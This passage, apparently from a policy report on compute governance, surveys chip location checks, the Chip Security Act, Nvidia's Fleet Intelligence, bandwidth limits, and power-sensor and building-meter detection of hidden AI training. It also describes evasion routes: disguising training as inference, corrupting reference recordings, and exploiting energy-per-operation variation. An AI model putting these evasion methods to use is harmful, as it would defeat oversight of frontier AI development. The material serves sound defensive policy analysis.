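Location checks are the most developed of these controls, because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling. They rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from Singapore, could not reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, since networks also add delays.

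Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. Scher and Thiergart see the chip's secret key as the main weak point, because someone who extracted it could answer from another machine in the right country.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. According to Eastland, the bill directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

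The bill is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reports that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval the bill needed to go into the final annual defence package. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

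Nvidia has also changed its position on chip tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called it untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. xAI had about twice that many in Colossus alone in early 2025.

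Fleet Intelligence began as an optional Nvidia service for keeping large numbers of GPUs healthy. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, and a cryptographic check confirms that nobody has altered the GPU. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system estimates location from these readings and communication delays. Nvidia also inspects customers' sites but has not said what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

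Neither the bill nor the software enforces a compute threshold, because a chip can be where it should be and still be used to train an unreported model. Both could help indirectly by revealing where data centres are, since a government can't count the operations at a site it doesn't know about. With Fleet Intelligence, one company can also collect readings from chips at many cloud providers. If Nvidia kept enough of that data, it could estimate the computation at each site, but a regulator using those estimates would have to trust Nvidia as well as the readings.

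### Limits on data between groups of chips

A bandwidth limit lets a group of chips exchange data quickly among themselves but slows their connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside connection is fast enough for the text that enters and leaves during inference, but too slow for the gradients that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building to check the cables and watch for changes, but they would not need access to anyone's code.

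A group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations. To finish in 100 days, a developer would have to combine about 23 such groups, which the limit is meant to prevent.

In ordinary training, each copy of the earlier 200-billion-parameter model exchanges about 190 million gigabytes over the run. Ansari mentions a proposal, from a US request for comment, to limit communication outside an approved group to 1 gigabyte per second. If the limit applied to the group as a whole, the exchanges alone would take six years. If the limit applied to each of the 128 chips separately, the exchanges would take about 17 days, which would hardly slow the developer down.

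Low-communication training undermines even the stricter limit. By cutting traffic to a five-hundredth, it would let a group complete all its exchanges in four and a half days at 1 gigabyte per second. A much lower limit might still work, since a 500-token answer is only a couple of kilobytes of text, but nobody has published an analysis of which limit would stop frontier training and still allow legitimate work.

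Scher and Thiergart consider bandwidth limits one of the more promising options and think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. But Ansari rates limits on the chip as speculative, partly because low-communication training keeps improving. They roughly agree about limits in network equipment outside the chip, which Ansari calls near-term.

The bigger problem for a shared platform is that limiting the links between chips would also restrict scientific work. A climate model running on thousands of chips needs fast links between all of them, so the operator of a national supercomputer could not accept such a limit on the whole machine. The limit would suit a data centre whose operator has promised to run only inference.

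### A probe on the power cable

A sensor outside the chip needs no new chip design. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models in training and inference, plus 25 workloads unrelated to AI.

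The classifier first detected whether a recording showed AI work, then whether that work was training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on models it had not been trained on. The weight update was especially useful for telling training from inference, because memory speed limits that step and power draw dips briefly in a way that inference does not reproduce. The classifier worked almost as well with only one reading in 256, so a cheaper sensor might be enough.

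Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, each of which made the training 28% to 69% slower. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but 48% to 88% for the one that was hardest to detect. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised the detection rate for that disguise to at least 98%.

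Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to answer a different question, whether a chip is doing what its operator declared. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that looked different, so it needed no examples of hidden training. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference, and the detector caught all of them, typically within three seconds.

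It also raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. With so little inference data, the true rate during inference could be as high as about six false alarms an hour. Even one per 8.8 hours would be too many if each chip had its own monitor, because a cluster of 2,900 H100s, enough to reach 10^25 operations in 100 days, would produce about 330 an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore isolated alarms, since a run of that size has to occupy many chips at once, but neither experiment tested this because each used only one GPU.

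More worryingly, the check can fail without any sign of trouble. It depends on reference recordings that the inspector makes while the operator runs the chip. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor will classify training as normal. It then misses hidden training and raises no alarms the rest of the time, just as a working monitor would. Forgetting to record a permitted kind of work is a more obvious mistake, because the monitor usually raises alarms whenever the chip does that work.

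Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and occasionally test the monitor with work they know is training. The test has to resemble the hidden work they are worried about, because even a corrupted monitor may catch ordinary training, which is easy to spot.

Classifiers and checks against declared work fail in different ways. When Kimpson ran Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on the new recordings, the version strengthened against disguises labelled all of the prompt-reading phase of inference as training. The original version rarely made that mistake but missed one kind of hidden training completely. A check against declared work avoids this problem, but only if the inspector has recorded everything the operator is allowed to run. That may be realistic for a data centre that serves a few models, but not for a university cluster where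 hundreds of researchers change their programs every week.

### Power meters for a whole building

A meter on a building's power supply would be much easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the pattern that a large training run repeats about once a second. The pattern speeds up and slows down, so they used a method that tracks those changes.

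In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight ways of hiding training that were tested worked well, and even that one failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small experiments, it also required roughly two to three and a half times as much computation to train an equally good model. The detection method has not yet been tested in a real data centre, and it would also react to any other program with a similar rhythm.

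Enforcing a threshold also requires a count of operations, and power draw is a poor guide to that count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that the energy per operation on an A100 varied by a factor of about 25, from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mostly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. An operator could declare high-energy operations, perform low-energy ones, and use the leftover energy for hidden work.

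They expressed the result as the largest amount of hidden computation that a power meter cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format:

```
actually hidden in their experiment:            0.41
worst case for a meter plus a format check:     1.16
worst case with every extra check they assumed: 0.059
```

The worst case can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

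The lowest figure holds only if the inspector re-runs the declared work on similar hardware and knows the chip's clock speed, which no outside sensor can yet measure. The hidden work must also resemble the two pieces of a language model that were measured.

If these shares carried over to H100s, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could hide 10^25 operations in about a month at a share of 0.41. At 0.059, hiding 10^25 operations would take more than six months, and hiding 10^26 would take more than five years. A power meter with every extra check might therefore be good enough for the American threshold of 10^26 operations but not for the EU's threshold of 10^25.

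### Jobs, accounts and hardware side by side

| | Job screening | Account controls | Hardware controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available | Size and declared purpose of each job | Customer's identity and total use | Operations, location, data flow or power draw, depending on the mechanism |
| Timing | Before a job starts | When the customer signs up and as use adds up | Mostly while the chip runs |
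| Who must be honest | The operator, and the customer about the purpose | The operator, and the customer about its owners | The chipmaker or the inspectors |
| Coverage | Jobs that pass through the operator's scheduler | All of a provider's customers, including those who rent whole machines | Potentially any data centre, including a developer's own |
| Cost | Low: software and some staff time | Moderate: identity checks and legal work | Low for location checks, high for new chips or inspectors at every site |
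| Privacy | The operator learns what customers plan to train | The operator learns who owns its customers | Location reveals little, but fast power readings may reveal a lot |
| Readiness | The parts exist, but no platform is known to enforce an AI threshold this way | Some in use, including under the US remote-access rule | Location checks in use, sensors in the laboratory, meters and licences years away |

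The privacy entry for hardware concerns what a sensor's recordings could reveal. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a neural network's design and weights. A probe used to detect hidden training could therefore help someone steal a model, so a developer would have good reason to worry about who holds the recordings. A slow meter on the whole building is probably less of a risk.

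### Combining them

Hardware controls would not replace job records, because an inspector needs something to compare the measurements with. Kimpson's detector needs a declaration, and a scheduler's log already provides one. The log also becomes much more believable when it matches readings from a sensor the operator doesn't control.

Scher and Thiergart describe how an inspector could use such a log. The data centre accounts for its chip-hours, and the inspector verifies as many as possible. The two then check whether the unverified chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden run. Verification could include re-running a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart admit that such a facility would be hard to set up.

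A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10^25 operations takes at least 1.4 million of them, even if the chips work at their 8-bit peak throughout. To rule out such a run, the inspector would have to verify more than 98% of the year's chip-hours. To rule out a run of 10^26 operations, the inspector would have to verify about 84%. A developer could also spread a run over several data centres, so the inspector would have to add together the unverified hours at all of them.

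On shared platforms, a government could start by screening jobs and accounts, because operators have most of the tools needed and usually little reason to lie about a customer's work. A developer's own data centre needs outside checks. Inspectors could count the chips on site and compare the job log with readings from their own power meter. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and these cost very little. On-chip meters could do some of this work if they ever become available.

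Eventually, a log will list a week of inference while the power readings look like training. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm the way nuclear inspectors treat an anomaly, as grounds for investigation, not proof of a violation. The operator may have changed its software and forgotten to update the declaration. Inspectors could ask for the job's settings and re-run part of the job before anyone accuses the company of hiding a model.
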